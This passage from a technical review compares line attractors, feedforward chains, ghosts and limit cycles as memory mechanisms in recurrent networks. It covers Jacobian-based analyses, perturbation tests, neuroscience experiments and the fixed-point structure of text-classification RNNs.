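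Two recent methods avoid relying on a single tolerance. Koch and Nandan (2026) present one of them, GhostID, in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*. The algorithm finds the slowest points along a trajectory, checks that the state later leaves the neighbourhood, and looks for an eigenvalue that changes from negative to positive as the state passes. In the ghost above, the eigenvalue is $2x$, so it changes sign at the centre. Along the altered line it is $-0.003$ everywhere, so GhostID would not classify that line as a ghost.

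In a coral-reef model, one trajectory slowed first near a saddle and later near a ghost, and GhostID correctly identified only the ghost. It also correctly found no ghosts in a neuron model whose variables change at different speeds. Koch and Nandan have not proved that every ghost produces the change of sign, and they note that other mechanisms might produce it too.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling* fits a polynomial to the motion on a curved surface that passes through a fixed point. In a 256-unit memory network, the fitted model showed that an apparent ring attractor consisted of two slow paths from an unstable fixed point to a stable one. The model gives the flow between slow points as well as their locations. The method uses a gap between slow and fast eigenvalues to choose the surface, so it would not suit a feedforward chain, whose eigenvalues are all equal.

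### When the eigenvalues hide the memory

The chain poses a different problem because the states that hold its memory are not slow. In discrete time, a chain of 100 stages with links of 1 has only one fixed point, at zero activity. While a pulse crosses the chain, activity falls by 1 at one stage and rises by 1 at the next, so $q = \frac12(1 + 1) = 1$ at every step.

The eigenvalues at the fixed point are all zero, as the section on chains showed, and don't reveal the memory. The chain is a linear network, so linearization loses nothing, and the Jacobian describes the network exactly at every state. Only reducing the Jacobian to its eigenvalues discards the information about the memory.

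Powers of the Jacobian $J$ reveal transient memory that its eigenvalues miss. With input weights $b$ and output weights $c$, the terms $c^\top J^k b$ are the linearized network's impulse response. For the 100-stage chain with input to the first stage and a summed output, this response stays at 1 for 100 steps. The largest singular value of $J^k$ is also 1 up to $k = 99$ and 0 from $k = 100$, although every eigenvalue of every power is 0. This singular value gives the largest response that any input of unit size can produce, so one should also check $J^k b$ for the input the network actually receives. In the chain, for example, an input to the last stage disappears after one step.

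Some studies condense their results even further. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) sampled 1,000 states from each memory period, kept the 100 slowest points, and computed the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each. Averaging such values can reveal a slow pattern, but it can't distinguish a chain of two stages from a chain of 100, because the average would be 0 for both.

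### Sequences far from a fixed point

In a nonlinear network the Jacobian itself can be the wrong one. Suppose a marker $p$ moves one place along a row of units at each step and allows only the marked unit to pass on a running total:

$$p_k(t+1) = p_{k-1}(t), \qquad x_k(t+1) = p_{k-1}(t)\,\big(x_{k-1}(t) + u(t)\big).$$

This is a simplified version of the gated sequences that Brown and colleagues proposed for evidence accumulation. At the fixed point, where the marker and the total are both zero, the derivative of $x_k$ with respect to $x_{k-1}$ is $p_{k-1} = 0$. The Jacobian there has no links that could carry a total, and raising it to higher powers does not create any. On the trajectory, the marked unit's link is 1, which preserves the total.

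The remedy is to compute a Jacobian at each state the network visits and multiply them in order:

$$\Delta x(T) \approx J(T-1)\,\cdots\,J(1)\,J(0)\,\Delta x(0).$$

The product of the Jacobians along a trajectory predicts how a small displacement from that trajectory changes over an interval. Its largest singular value is the largest factor by which any such displacement can grow between the start and end of the interval.

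Inspecting the eigenvalues at each visited state separately is not enough. For example, if the limit cycle $d\rho/dt = \rho(1-\rho^2)$ completes one lap per unit of time, its Jacobians yield three different results.

| Source of the Jacobian | Eigenvalues | What they suggest after one lap |
|---|---|---|
| The centre, its only fixed point | $1 \pm 6.28i$ | Every displacement grows 2.7-fold |
| Any single state on the cycle | $-1 \pm 6.20i$ | Every displacement shrinks to about 37% |
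| The product around the cycle | 1 and 0.14 | A shift along the orbit persists, and one off it shrinks to 14% |

Only the last row is correct. Taken individually, the Jacobians on the cycle wrongly suggest that the network forgets, because their eigenvalues don't capture how the eigenvectors turn as the state moves.

The fixed point does give the right speed of rotation, since $6.28$ is one lap per unit of time. Sussillo and Barak found similar agreement in a 200-unit network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. The eigenvalues at the corresponding fixed points closely matched the target frequencies, although the oscillations stayed far from those points. They checked that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories. A fixed point can therefore explain activity far from it, but one needs a check like this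 before relying on it.

A further tool combines the Jacobians with the input weights. The *reachability Gramian* measures how far inputs can push the state in each direction over a given period. For a fixed Jacobian and 100 steps, it is

$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{99} J^k b\, b^\top (J^k)^\top.$$

For the 100-stage chain with input to the first stage, $G$ has 100 eigenvalues of 1. For a 100-unit line attractor that receives its input along the line, with an input vector of length 1, $G$ has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of 0. The sum is 100 in both cases, so a researcher who reports only the sum, a common measure of average reachability, would miss that the chain spreads its inputs over 100 directions while the line attractor accumulates them in one.

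### A line attractor that amplifies

A correct fixed-point analysis can still leave out much of a network's behaviour. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Every state on the first axis is a fixed point, and any state off the axis lands on it after one step, so this is a true line attractor. But an input at right angles to the line can still change the memory. From the origin, an input of 1 to the second unit puts the state at $(0,1)$, and the next step moves it to $(10,0)$, where it remains, so the memory has shifted by 10.

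The right eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is $r = (1,0)$, which points along the line. The left eigenvector is $\ell = (1,10)$, so the size of the shift is $\ell \cdot (0,1) = 10$. Orthogonal projection onto the line would predict the wrong outcome, as in the two-unit example from the first section.

If this network's link were 0 instead of 10, it would have the same line of fixed points and the same eigenvalues. But if independent noise of variance 1 enters each unit at every step, the stored value has a variance of 10,000 after 100 steps with a link of 10, and only 100 with a link of 0. The link also makes the memory more sensitive to errors in the weights, as it did in the amplifying pair from the section on slow points. In this network, a stray connection of 0.001 from the first unit back to the second raises the eigenvalue from 1 to about 1.01.

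"Line attractor" describes which activity persists, while "non-normal" describes whether activity patterns drive one another before the network settles. A trained network can have a line attractor and also depend on one-way links between patterns to load its inputs onto that line. An analysis should therefore report left eigenvectors along with eigenvalues and right eigenvectors.

### Estimating Jacobians without the weights

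Software can compute exact Jacobians for an artificial network by differentiating its update rule. For recorded activity, researchers have to estimate the Jacobians, and a model that predicts the activity well may still have the wrong derivatives. Suppose all the recorded states of the network above lie on the first axis. These states never change, so every matrix whose first column is $(1,0)$ predicts them perfectly. The link of 10 is in the second column, which researchers can't estimate from this recording.

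*Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* (Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with JacobianODE, which trains a neural network to output the Jacobian directly and sums the Jacobian's effects along a path to predict later states. A second training term uses the fact that the Jacobian is a derivative, so its integral around any closed loop must be zero. Loops that leave the recorded trajectories constrain the Jacobian in directions that the predictions alone would leave undetermined.

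JacobianODE was tested on a 128-unit network trained on a working-memory task, where the true Jacobians could be calculated. With 5% noise in the training data, its Jacobian estimates had an average error of 167, compared with 294 for a standard model that learns the dynamics first and then differentiates them. The two models predicted the network's activity about equally well. Using JacobianODE's estimates to steer the network towards chosen wrong answers succeeded nearly as often as using the true Jacobians.

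*Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses another constraint, training a single model to predict both where each state goes and how the distances between neighbouring states change. Both approaches need data in which nearby states differ in the relevant directions. Noise in the training data sometimes improved JacobianODE's estimates, which Eisen and colleagues attribute to the extra information about states around the trajectory. They leave partly observed systems to future work, so the method does not yet solve the problem of unrecorded neurons. They also advise caution in comparing reachability between individual moments.

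## Which perturbations tell the mechanisms apart?

The activity that follows a perturbation can distinguish mechanisms that look identical in an undisturbed trial, because the perturbation puts the network in a state it would not have reached by itself. Four small systems from earlier sections illustrate the expected responses: a line attractor, a chain of $N$ stages with links of 1 and a summed output, the ghost $dx/dt = \mu + x^2$ with $\mu = 10^{-4}$, and the circular limit cycle.

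### Kicking one unit at a time

A *kick* is a brief perturbation that adds $\delta$ to the network's state. In a linear network with recurrent weights $W$ and output weights $c$, a kick changes the output $m$ steps later by $c^\top W^m \delta$, regardless of what the network was storing.

In the chain, a unit kick to stage $k$ raises the output by 1 at once. It then moves one stage per step, reaches stage $N$ after $N-k$ steps and disappears on the next step. The output therefore includes it for

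$$N - k + 1$$

steps. With 100 stages, a kick to stage 1 lasts 100 steps, a kick to stage 60 lasts 41, and a kick to stage 100 lasts one.

In a line attractor, the left eigenvector $\ell$ satisfies $\ell^\top W = \ell^\top$, so the number $\ell^\top x$ stays constant while there is no input. A kick changes this number by $\ell^\top \delta$. Once all activity off the line has decayed, the state must rest at the point on the line that has the new value. If $r$ is the direction of the line, scaled so that $\ell^\top r = 1$, the kick has moved the memory by

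$$(\ell^\top \delta)\, r.$$

In the two-unit network from the first section, with $\ell = (1,1)$ and $r = (1,0)$, the sum of the two activities stays constant after a kick. A kick of $(0.3, 0.4)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.2)$, then $(0.6, 0.1)$, and approaches $(0.7, 0)$.

If one briefly perturbs each unit in turn, the choice of unit determines how long the effect lasts in a chain and how large the permanent effect is in a line attractor.

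When the stages are patterns spread over all the units, each unit belongs to several stages, so a kick to one unit has a less regular effect. In the three-unit hidden chain, a kick of size 1 to the first unit changes the summed output by 1, then 0.33, then 0.67 and then 0. The effect of a kick still never lasts longer than the chain, whichever unit receives it.

### Changing the time of the kick

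The chain and the line attractor are both linear, so each responds to a kick in the same way whenever it arrives. Repeating the kick later therefore cannot distinguish them, but it can reveal a ghost or a cycle. The table gives the escape time of a state that starts at $x = 0$ in the ghost and receives one kick of 0.01 towards the exit.

| Time of the kick | Escape time |
|---|---|
| No kick | 157 |
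| 0 | 79 |
| 50 | 107 |
| 100 | 137 |

The later the kick, the less waiting time remains for it to remove.

On the limit cycle, the same horizontal kick can advance or delay every later lap, depending on the phase at which it arrives (section on cycles).

Even in a chain, the effect of briefly silencing a unit depends on timing, because silencing removes whatever the unit holds at that moment. If the chain contains a single input, silencing stage 30 erases the memory when the input is at that stage and otherwise does nothing. In a line attractor whose activity is spread evenly over 100 units, silencing any one of them removes 1% of the memory at any time.

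### Transplanting a state or removing a pattern

With full access to a network, a researcher can test whether states from different times are interchangeable by copying the network's state at one time and inserting it at another. If the network receives no changing input, its future depends only on its current state, so the transplanted state will continue as it would have at its original time.

If a pulse reaches stage $t$ of a 100-stage chain at step $t$, replacing the state at step 20 with the state from step 80 moves the pulse to stage 80, so it leaves the output after step 40 instead of step 100. In a line attractor at rest, the states at steps 20 and 80 are the same, so the replacement changes nothing.

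A transplant can also reveal an external clock. In the gated sequences of Brown and colleagues, a signal from outside the network activates the units for the current position. If a total is transplanted into unit 80 while the signal is activating unit 20, the total can't move to another unit, and the network loses it.

Removing a pattern means subtracting the state's component along it at every step. Removing stage $k$ of a chain shortens the memory of every input to $k-1$ steps. Removing the line's own pattern from a line attractor erases the memory, but other patterns may matter only while an input is arriving. In the previous section's line attractor with a link of 10, removing the second unit's activity leaves a stored value unchanged but blocks all input through that unit. One should therefore try the removal both during and after the input.

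Removing the activity along the line once can fail to prevent a memory from forming. In the two-unit network with $\ell = (1,1)$, an input of $(0,1)$ has no component along the line when it arrives, so setting the first unit to zero at that moment changes nothing and a memory of size 1 still forms. Subtracting $(\ell^\top x)\,r$ instead leaves $(-1, 1)$, which decays to zero.

The predictions for all four mechanisms are as follows.

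| Test | Line attractor | Chain | Ghost | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer silent delay | Output stays level | Output drops to zero after the last stage | State escapes | Output repeats |
| Kick along the memory direction | Shift persists | Shift lasts until it reaches the end | Escape time changes | Timing of all later laps changes |
| Kick off the memory direction | Decays if $\ell^\top\delta = 0$ | Decays if it misses every stage | Decays | Decays back to the orbit |
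| Same kick at another time | Same effect | Same effect | Effect depends on the distance to the exit | Effect depends on the phase |
| Late state inserted early | No change | Memory ends sooner | State escapes sooner | Output skips part of a lap |
| Continued removal of one pattern | Removing the line's pattern erases the memory | Memory ends at the removed stage | Removing motion along the slow direction prevents escape | Removing one of the two coordinates stops the rotation |

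For an approximate line attractor, "persists" and "no change" hold only as far as its slow drift allows.

### Two weaker tests

Uniform weight scaling is an easy but not very informative test. Reducing every weight by 1% makes a chain and a line attractor leak equally until activity reaches the end of the chain, as shown in the section on chains.

Deleting a single connection disrupts a chain more than a line attractor. In a line attractor of 100 units whose 10,000 weights are all 0.01, the deletion lowers the eigenvalue from 1 to 0.9999. In a 100-stage chain, deleting the link after stage 60 limits every memory to 60 steps. If each stage is a pattern of activity $q_k$ with length 1 rather than a single unit, the equivalent change is to subtract $q_{61}q_{60}^\top$ from the weight matrix $W$.

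Small random kicks are a weak test because they mostly miss the activity patterns that store the memory. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and stores its memory in either one persistent pattern or a chain of 20 patterns, while all other activity vanishes within one time step. A random kick of length 1 typically has a component of 0.03 along the persistent pattern, or 0.14 within the chain. In both networks, about 98% or more of the kick's squared size vanishes within that step, so rapid recovery is not evidence for a line attractor. Averaging the output over many random kicks weakens the test further, because their effects have random signs and cancel.

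Even a well-chosen perturbation can mislead if its effect is observed too briefly. A perturbation of 0.001 at the centre of the ghost grows to only 0.00102 after 10 time units, so it appears to persist as it would in a line attractor. After 100 units it has grown to 0.0041.

### Silencing half of the eye-position integrator

Biological experiments rarely allow such precise changes. In the goldfish circuit that holds the eyes still, one population of neurons fires faster as the eyes move to one side, while an opposing population slows down. A leading hypothesis held that each population sustains its own firing by inhibiting the other, so that mutual inhibition acts as positive feedback.

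The two-unit line attractor from the section on slow points works in just this way, and it shows what silencing should do. With the second unit silent, the first follows

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + 1,$$

so every stored value drifts to $x_1 = 1$ within a few time constants. Losing one population should ruin the memory over the whole range.

*Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator* (2007) reports a test of this prediction. The experimenters silenced one population with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, while measuring eye position and the other population's firing. In other experiments, they silenced part of a population and recorded from the rest. The drifts affected only half the range of eye positions. The proposed explanation is that each population can sustain its own activity and the inhibition between them coordinates the two. In the accompanying network models, synapses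 respond only when their input exceeds a threshold.

The result is strong evidence against one particular wiring of the line attractor. It doesn't distinguish a line attractor from a chain, since each population could sustain its activity by either mechanism.

### A large displacement that changes little

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys as they prepared and made reaches. In two monkeys, they used 200-millisecond pulses of light to excite neurons that carried a light-sensitive protein. The pulses moved the network's state farther than the largest distance between any two states in undisturbed trials. Yet the displacement faded quickly after the light went off, and the hand's path did not change.

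A linear model fitted only to undisturbed trials wrongly predicted that activity would decay slowly in the directions in which it normally varies, and much of the displacement lay in those directions.

A network with two activity patterns shows how this error can arise. Let

$$s(t+1) = 0.99\,s(t), \qquad a(t+1) = 5\,s(t).$$

A perturbation to $s$ persists, but a perturbation to $a$ vanishes in one step. The left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.99 has no component along $a$, which cannot be determined from undisturbed activity. In undisturbed activity, $a$ accounts for 96% of the summed squared activity and is always about five times $s$, so the rule $a(t+1) = 0.99\,a(t)$ fits perfectly even though $a$ does not sustain itself.

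O'Shea and colleagues found a similar separation in a model of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units. They confined the task's slow dynamics to a subspace with 1% as many dimensions as units, and fitted the model without any stimulated trials. The model still reproduced the rapid recovery. Stimulating the excitatory units produced a large joint rise in excitation and inhibition, through the balanced amplification described in the section on non-normality, and the two then cancelled. Only about a tenth of the length of a random perturbation falls in the slow subspace, because the expected fraction is $\sqrt{K/N}$ for $K$ slow dimensions among $N$ units.

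Rapid recovery would also occur if input from other regions steered the cortex along a fixed path. To test this, the experimenters used electrical stimulation in two more monkeys. Its effects lasted longer, and in some sessions, mainly with stimulation of primary motor cortex, it visibly deflected the hand, which is evidence against a fixed path. None of these reaching tasks required a running sum, but the light experiment suggests that in studies of integration, a perturbation along the directions of greatest variance may not affect the memory at all.

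A perturbation can also affect a memory without appearing to act on it, like the perturbation at right angles to the line in the previous section. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes networks, fitted to neural recordings, in which activity orthogonal to the stimulus, choice and movement directions drives the decision.

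### Pushing activity along a line in the hypothalamus

Vinograd and colleagues perturbed individual neurons. They held mice's heads still while the mice watched other mice fight, and fitted the same kind of switching linear model that Nair and colleagues had used. After removing the other mice, they used a laser to activate five neurons that contributed strongly to the model's slow pattern. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

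In eight mice, activity along the slow pattern rose with successive pulses and did not return to its starting level between them. In seven mice, activating five neurons from a faster pattern produced only a brief response. When the experimenters first moved the state along the slow pattern and then perturbed it along the faster one, activity returned to the shifted position. Activating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither pattern did not move the state along either one.

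These results match the line attractor's predictions for perturbations along and off the line. They also make slow sensory input a less likely explanation, because the fight was over and the laser supplied the input. The slow rise appeared even in untargeted neurons more than 50 micrometres away, so it did not depend only on a slow process inside the stimulated cells.

Activity stopped rising after the third pulse, which Vinograd and colleagues attribute to the line's finite length. A leak would also make each increment smaller than the last, but probably not by enough to stop the rise. With a time constant of 50 seconds, the shortest in their observed range, four equal pulses would raise activity to 1, 1.64, 2.06 and 2.33 times the first response.

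A chain remains possible. Vinograd and colleagues' circuit models fit best when the effects of connections lasted about 20 seconds. With such slow connections, a chain of only five stages could hold a signal for roughly 100 seconds. It could also add up several pulses and recover from perturbations to neurons outside the chain.

Stimulating single neurons could help tell the two mechanisms apart. In a chain, the effect of stimulation should fade sooner in late-stage neurons than in early-stage neurons, and if neuron A excites neuron B, B should not excite A. Vinograd and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and found a clear influence in about 36% of the tested pairs within the slow group. An average over such pairs can't show whether the influence runs one way or both, so it would be useful to compare A's effect on B with B's effect on A.

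*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a related test in freely behaving female mice. Briefly inhibiting the same hypothalamic region pushed activity off the line at several positions, and it returned each time to the nearest fixed point of the fitted model. A model fitted only to undisturbed periods predicted the return, unlike the linear model of motor cortex. This result supports the fitted flow across the line but is weaker evidence for persistence along it. Continuing sensory input might also have helped to restore the activity.

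Other brain regions can also restore activity after a perturbation. In mice preparing a movement, premotor activity recovered quickly after experimenters silenced one hemisphere, but its selectivity for the planned movement did not recover after they silenced both.

### Natural variability in place of stimulation

Even without stimulation, neural activity varies between trials of the same kind. *Residual dynamics* treats this variation as a supply of small kicks. One subtracts the average trajectory for each condition, which leaves a residual $\delta(t)$ on every trial, and then fits a matrix to predict the next residual:

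$$\delta(t+1) \approx A_t\,\delta(t).$$

Subtracting the average removes the effect of any input that is the same on every trial. A line attractor should give an eigenvalue near 1 throughout a delay. An ideal chain should give links between patterns and eigenvalues near 0. These eigenvalues should be sensitive to estimation errors, as the pseudospectrum describes.

Measurement noise makes memory look shorter than it is. If the true eigenvalue is 0.99 and the noise variance is a quarter of the real residuals' variance, ordinary regression gives $0.99/1.25 = 0.79$. The estimated time constant is then 4.3 steps instead of 99.5. One remedy is to first predict each residual from earlier ones and use that prediction in the regression. This works because measurement errors at different times are independent.

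Variable input from another region has the opposite effect. Suppose a recorded region has feedback $\lambda_2$ and receives fluctuations that persist from step to step by a factor $\lambda_1$. After the activity has reached a steady state, the fitted eigenvalue is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{1 + \lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, this is 0.966. The fitted time constant is 28 steps, although the true ones are 9.5 and 1.4. Swapping the two values gives the same result, so the fit can't locate the slower feedback.

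In macaque prefrontal cortex during a decision task, residuals shrink throughout the trial, at rates that change over time. This is evidence against a local instability that drives the two choices apart. An eigenvalue close to 1 would be weaker evidence for a local line attractor, because fluctuations from outside the circuit can also produce one.

### What can a model learn from perturbations?

Stimulation can also make a fitted model more trustworthy. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, worked out conditions under which it does. In their model, a few hidden variables $x$ produce the observations $y$ through a function $f$, plus noise, and evolve as

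$$x(t+1) = m(t) \odot g(x(t)) + B u(t) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Here $u$ is the stimulation, $B$ specifies which hidden variables it reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The vector $m$ contains a 0 for each variable under stimulation and a 1 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Stimulation therefore replaces a variable's value, removing its dependence on the past, whereas a kick adds to the existing value.

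According to their theorem, if two such models give the same distribution of observations under every stimulation condition, their hidden variables are the same apart from order, scale and zero point. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The measurement noise preserves all information about the distribution of the noise-free signal, as Gaussian and Poisson noise do.
- Different hidden states produce different noise-free observations, and both $f$ and its inverse are smooth.
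- The function $g$ is smooth, and the hidden variables receive Gaussian noise in every direction.
- The Jacobian of $g$ is invertible at one state or more.
- Every hidden state remains possible under every stimulation condition.
- For each pair of hidden variables, some stimulation reaches exactly one of them.

Under the first four assumptions, two equivalent models can differ only by a linear change of coordinates and a shift. The last two assumptions rule out coordinate changes that mix the variables. If a stimulation cuts variable 1 off from its past but does not reach variable 2, a mixture of the two would have to be both independent of its past and dependent on it, which is impossible.

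Tolle and colleagues tested the method on three two-variable models of decision-making: decay to a point, a line attractor, and two wells separated by an unstable point. Each model produced 40 training trials of 20 seconds, with stimulation at random times and amplitudes from −3 to 3. A linear version of the method recovered the point and the line but merged the two wells into one. A nonlinear version recovered all three, as well as the limit cycles of two standard oscillators, the FitzHugh–Nagumo and Van der Pol models.

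None of these comparisons includes a feedforward chain. An exact discrete chain does not meet the theorem's conditions, because nothing drives its first stage and its last stage drives nothing, so its Jacobian is not invertible at any state. A continuous-time chain simulated in small steps does have an invertible Jacobian, since part of each stage's activity remains from one step to the next. Seven well-chosen stimulation patterns could then separate every pair among 100 stages, because each pattern either targets a stage or does not, which gives 128 combinations. But the observations would also have to distinguish all the hidden states, which 25 recorded neurons could not do for the 500-stage chain of Qian and colleagues.

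The method can show that one hidden variable drives another, but it cannot determine how strongly non-normal the circuit is in its own units, because it does not fix the scale of each hidden variable. Input-output data from a linear network have the same limitation. The line attractor in the test was also close to normal, with only about 10 degrees between its left and right eigenvectors.

Tolle and colleagues used the two-well system to compare stimulation schedules. Recovery of the hidden variables rose from near chance without stimulation to near perfect with about 600 pulses. With the number of pulses fixed, varying their amplitudes improved recovery by 1.86 standard deviations, and making their timing irregular improved it by 0.71. This makes sense because the data can identify the dynamics only around states the system has visited. Pulses synchronized with a cycle, for example, always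 arrive at the same phase.

They also found that a model could reconstruct the observations almost perfectly from the full recording and still have the wrong hidden dynamics. Free-running predictions from the initial state were a much better guide to whether the dynamics were right. In recordings from macaque prefrontal cortex with 685 stimulated trials, the nonlinear model's free-running predictions matched the responses to stimulation better than the linear model's did. This favours nonlinear dynamics but doesn't identify a particular mechanism.

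### An order of tests for an artificial network

A researcher with full access to an artificial network can set its state exactly and doesn't need to estimate its response from noisy trials. The tests that take the least effort and apply most generally should come first.

1. **Extend the silent delay.** Store several different totals, switch off the input and run the network for at least ten times the training horizon. Record both the output and the speed of the state. A level output with a moving state points towards a chain or another changing code.

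2. **Calculate the effect of every small kick.** The gradient of a later output with respect to the current state is $J(t)^\top \cdots J(t+m-1)^\top c$ for a delay of $m$ steps. Repeat this for many delays. In a line attractor it settles to a multiple of $\ell$. In the 100-stage chain it is 1 for the first $100-m$ stages and 0 for the rest. It grows as a state approaches the exit of a ghost, and on a cycle it eventually repeats with each lap. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* uses such gradients to choose a few neurons whose stimulation will change a simulated mouse's movement.

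3. **Apply real kicks.** Use the directions from step 2, along with directions that should have no lasting effect. Vary the size, the time and the stored total. A disagreement with the gradient shows where the linear approximation fails, and kicks well outside the normal range of activity may trigger dynamics that the task never uses.

4. **Transplant states.** Exchange states between early and late times, with the same total and then with different ones. Keep any clock or position signal at its original setting first, then move it along with the state.

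5. **Remove patterns and links.** Delete the candidate memory pattern during the input, during the delay and just before the response. For a suspected chain, delete one link between patterns and check that the memory shortens to the predicted length. As a control, delete an unrelated pattern with the same variance, because removing that much activity might damage the output by itself.

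## How well supported are the line attractors reported in trained networks?

Researchers have run some of these tests on trained networks that integrate, but rarely all of them on the same network. In their review, Khona and Fiete list three signs of an attractor in a real system: its states stay within a small subset of the possible states, return to that subset after a perturbation, and remain there for a long time without outside drive. Networks trained on sentiment classification come closest to showing all three.

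### Adding up good and bad words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated design and ordinary recurrent networks on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the most accurate network for each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset.

The task needs little more than addition. On IMDB, a *bag-of-words* model, which gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores, classified 88.5% of reviews correctly, and none of the four networks did better. High accuracy therefore suggests that a network keeps a running sum, but it doesn't show how the network does so.

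For each architecture, a search with the input switched off found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve whose main direction matched the output weights. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest activity pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest pattern keeps 84% of an input and the next two each keep about 17%. At the end of a 2,000-word document, the slowest pattern would keep only 14% of the first word's contribution.

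The left eigenvector of the slowest pattern separated the words as expected, with effects of opposite sign for favourable and unfavourable words and almost no effect for neutral ones. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve, so favourable words moved the state towards one end and unfavourable words towards the other.

The points were also slow enough for the task. The search accepted points where the mean squared change per unit was below $10^{-8}$, so a typical unit changed by less than 0.0001 per step. Unless the state speeds up, it would change by less than 0.018 over a 175-word review, which is small compared with a GRU unit's range of −1 to 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other tolerances but do not list them.

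The linear approximation is weaker evidence. Starting from the true state at each step, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10% of the state's length. An error of that size can be larger than the movement being predicted. If a state has length 10 and a word moves it by 0.5, predicting no movement gives an error of only 5%. Over many steps the approximation drifted away from the real network, and it classified reviews much less accurately. This is only weak evidence against a line attractor, because errors along the line persist just as inputs do, so they accumulate.

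The exception among the 12 networks was the ordinary recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation and was slightly less accurate than the bag-of-words model.

### How "not" changes the next word

Adding up the sentiment of each word can't capture the difference between "not bad" and "bad". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each Yelp review in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, so the network was also using word order. They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, to a region where the next word has a different effect. The state returns to the line within 5 to 10 words.

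Two variables are enough to build a simple version. Let $x$ be the running total, $u$ the score of the current word, and $m$ a short-lived memory of "not":

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \big(1 - 2m(t)\big)\,u(t), \qquad m(t+1) = 0.79\,m(t) + n(t).$$

The signal $n$ is 1 when the current word is "not" and 0 otherwise. If "good" has a score of 1, its effect on the total depends on how recently "not" appeared.

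| Words between "not" and "good" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of "good" on the total | −1 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

This system has a true line attractor, because without input every state with $m = 0$ stays where it is. The Jacobian on the line is diagonal, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.79, so it is normal. A network can therefore combine a line attractor with short-lived dynamics without non-normality. The recurrent eigenvalues don't show that the two memories interact, so one has to measure how the effect of an input changes with the state.

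In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's analysis of the 10,000 most common words, two activity patterns accounted for 96% of the variation in how modifier words displaced the network's state. Their average time constants were 2.6 and 4.3 words. When the main modifier patterns were removed at every step, accuracy fell about as far as it did with shuffled words, but the network still added up ordinary sentiment words. Removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the line attractor to add up sentiment and the short-lived patterns to handle context.

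### Could a chain or a ghost hold the sum?

The sentiment networks don't behave like a chain once their input stops. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started them from states that occurred during real reviews and switched off the input. In every case, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. In a chain, the state would keep moving until the last input reached the end.

Two results from the later GRU make it unlikely that its state stops because a short chain has emptied. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 uninformative tokens to the end of every review, and test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. They also found that the effect of a single word on the output shrank for about 50 steps and then levelled off at a lasting value. Two patterns with time constants of about 7 and 20 words caused most of the shrinkage, so words near the end of a review count for more.

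Rounding errors can't explain the slow eigenvalue either. Suppose a network contains a hidden chain of 256 stages. A stray connection with a weight of $10^{-7}$, roughly the rounding error in single precision, would give the chain's eigenvalues a time constant of only 16 steps. A time constant of 1,000 steps would require a weight of 0.77, and all 256 eigenvalues would then be equally slow.

These networks therefore probably don't store the sum in a chain. One-way links might still help load words onto the line. Both studies used left and right eigenvectors, but neither measured how non-normal the Jacobians were.

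A single ghost could not hold so many different totals, but a line of slow points could. The analysis doesn't determine which points on the curve, if any, are true fixed points. The padding test checked only whether each review stayed on the correct side. If the state drifted slowly outwards, a favourable review would stay favourable even though the state no longer recorded how favourable it was. The test also covered only fifty tokens, less than a third of the length of an average review. A stronger test would store several totals and follow them for about 1,750 steps.

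The evidence supports an approximate line attractor that works for the length of a review, but later descriptions can overstate this. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, for example, refers to a "line of stable fixed points".

### More than two classes

If these networks store running totals, the number of totals should depend on the task. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues tested this in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), using news topics, encyclopedia entries, star ratings and emotions.

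Networks trained to classify text into three topics had a triangle of approximate fixed points, and those trained on four topics had a tetrahedron. In general, $N$ classes needed $N-1$ dimensions, because the class probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of $(3,1,0)$ and $(5,3,2)$, for example, give the same probabilities. With two classes there is only one difference, which gives the line found in the sentiment networks.

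For star ratings, the networks used a plane rather than a line, even though the ratings have a natural order. One direction in the plane represented how favourable a word is, and the other how strongly it expresses an opinion. Several mild complaints therefore did not have the same effect as one "horrible". For two emotions that could each be present or absent, the fixed points formed a square.

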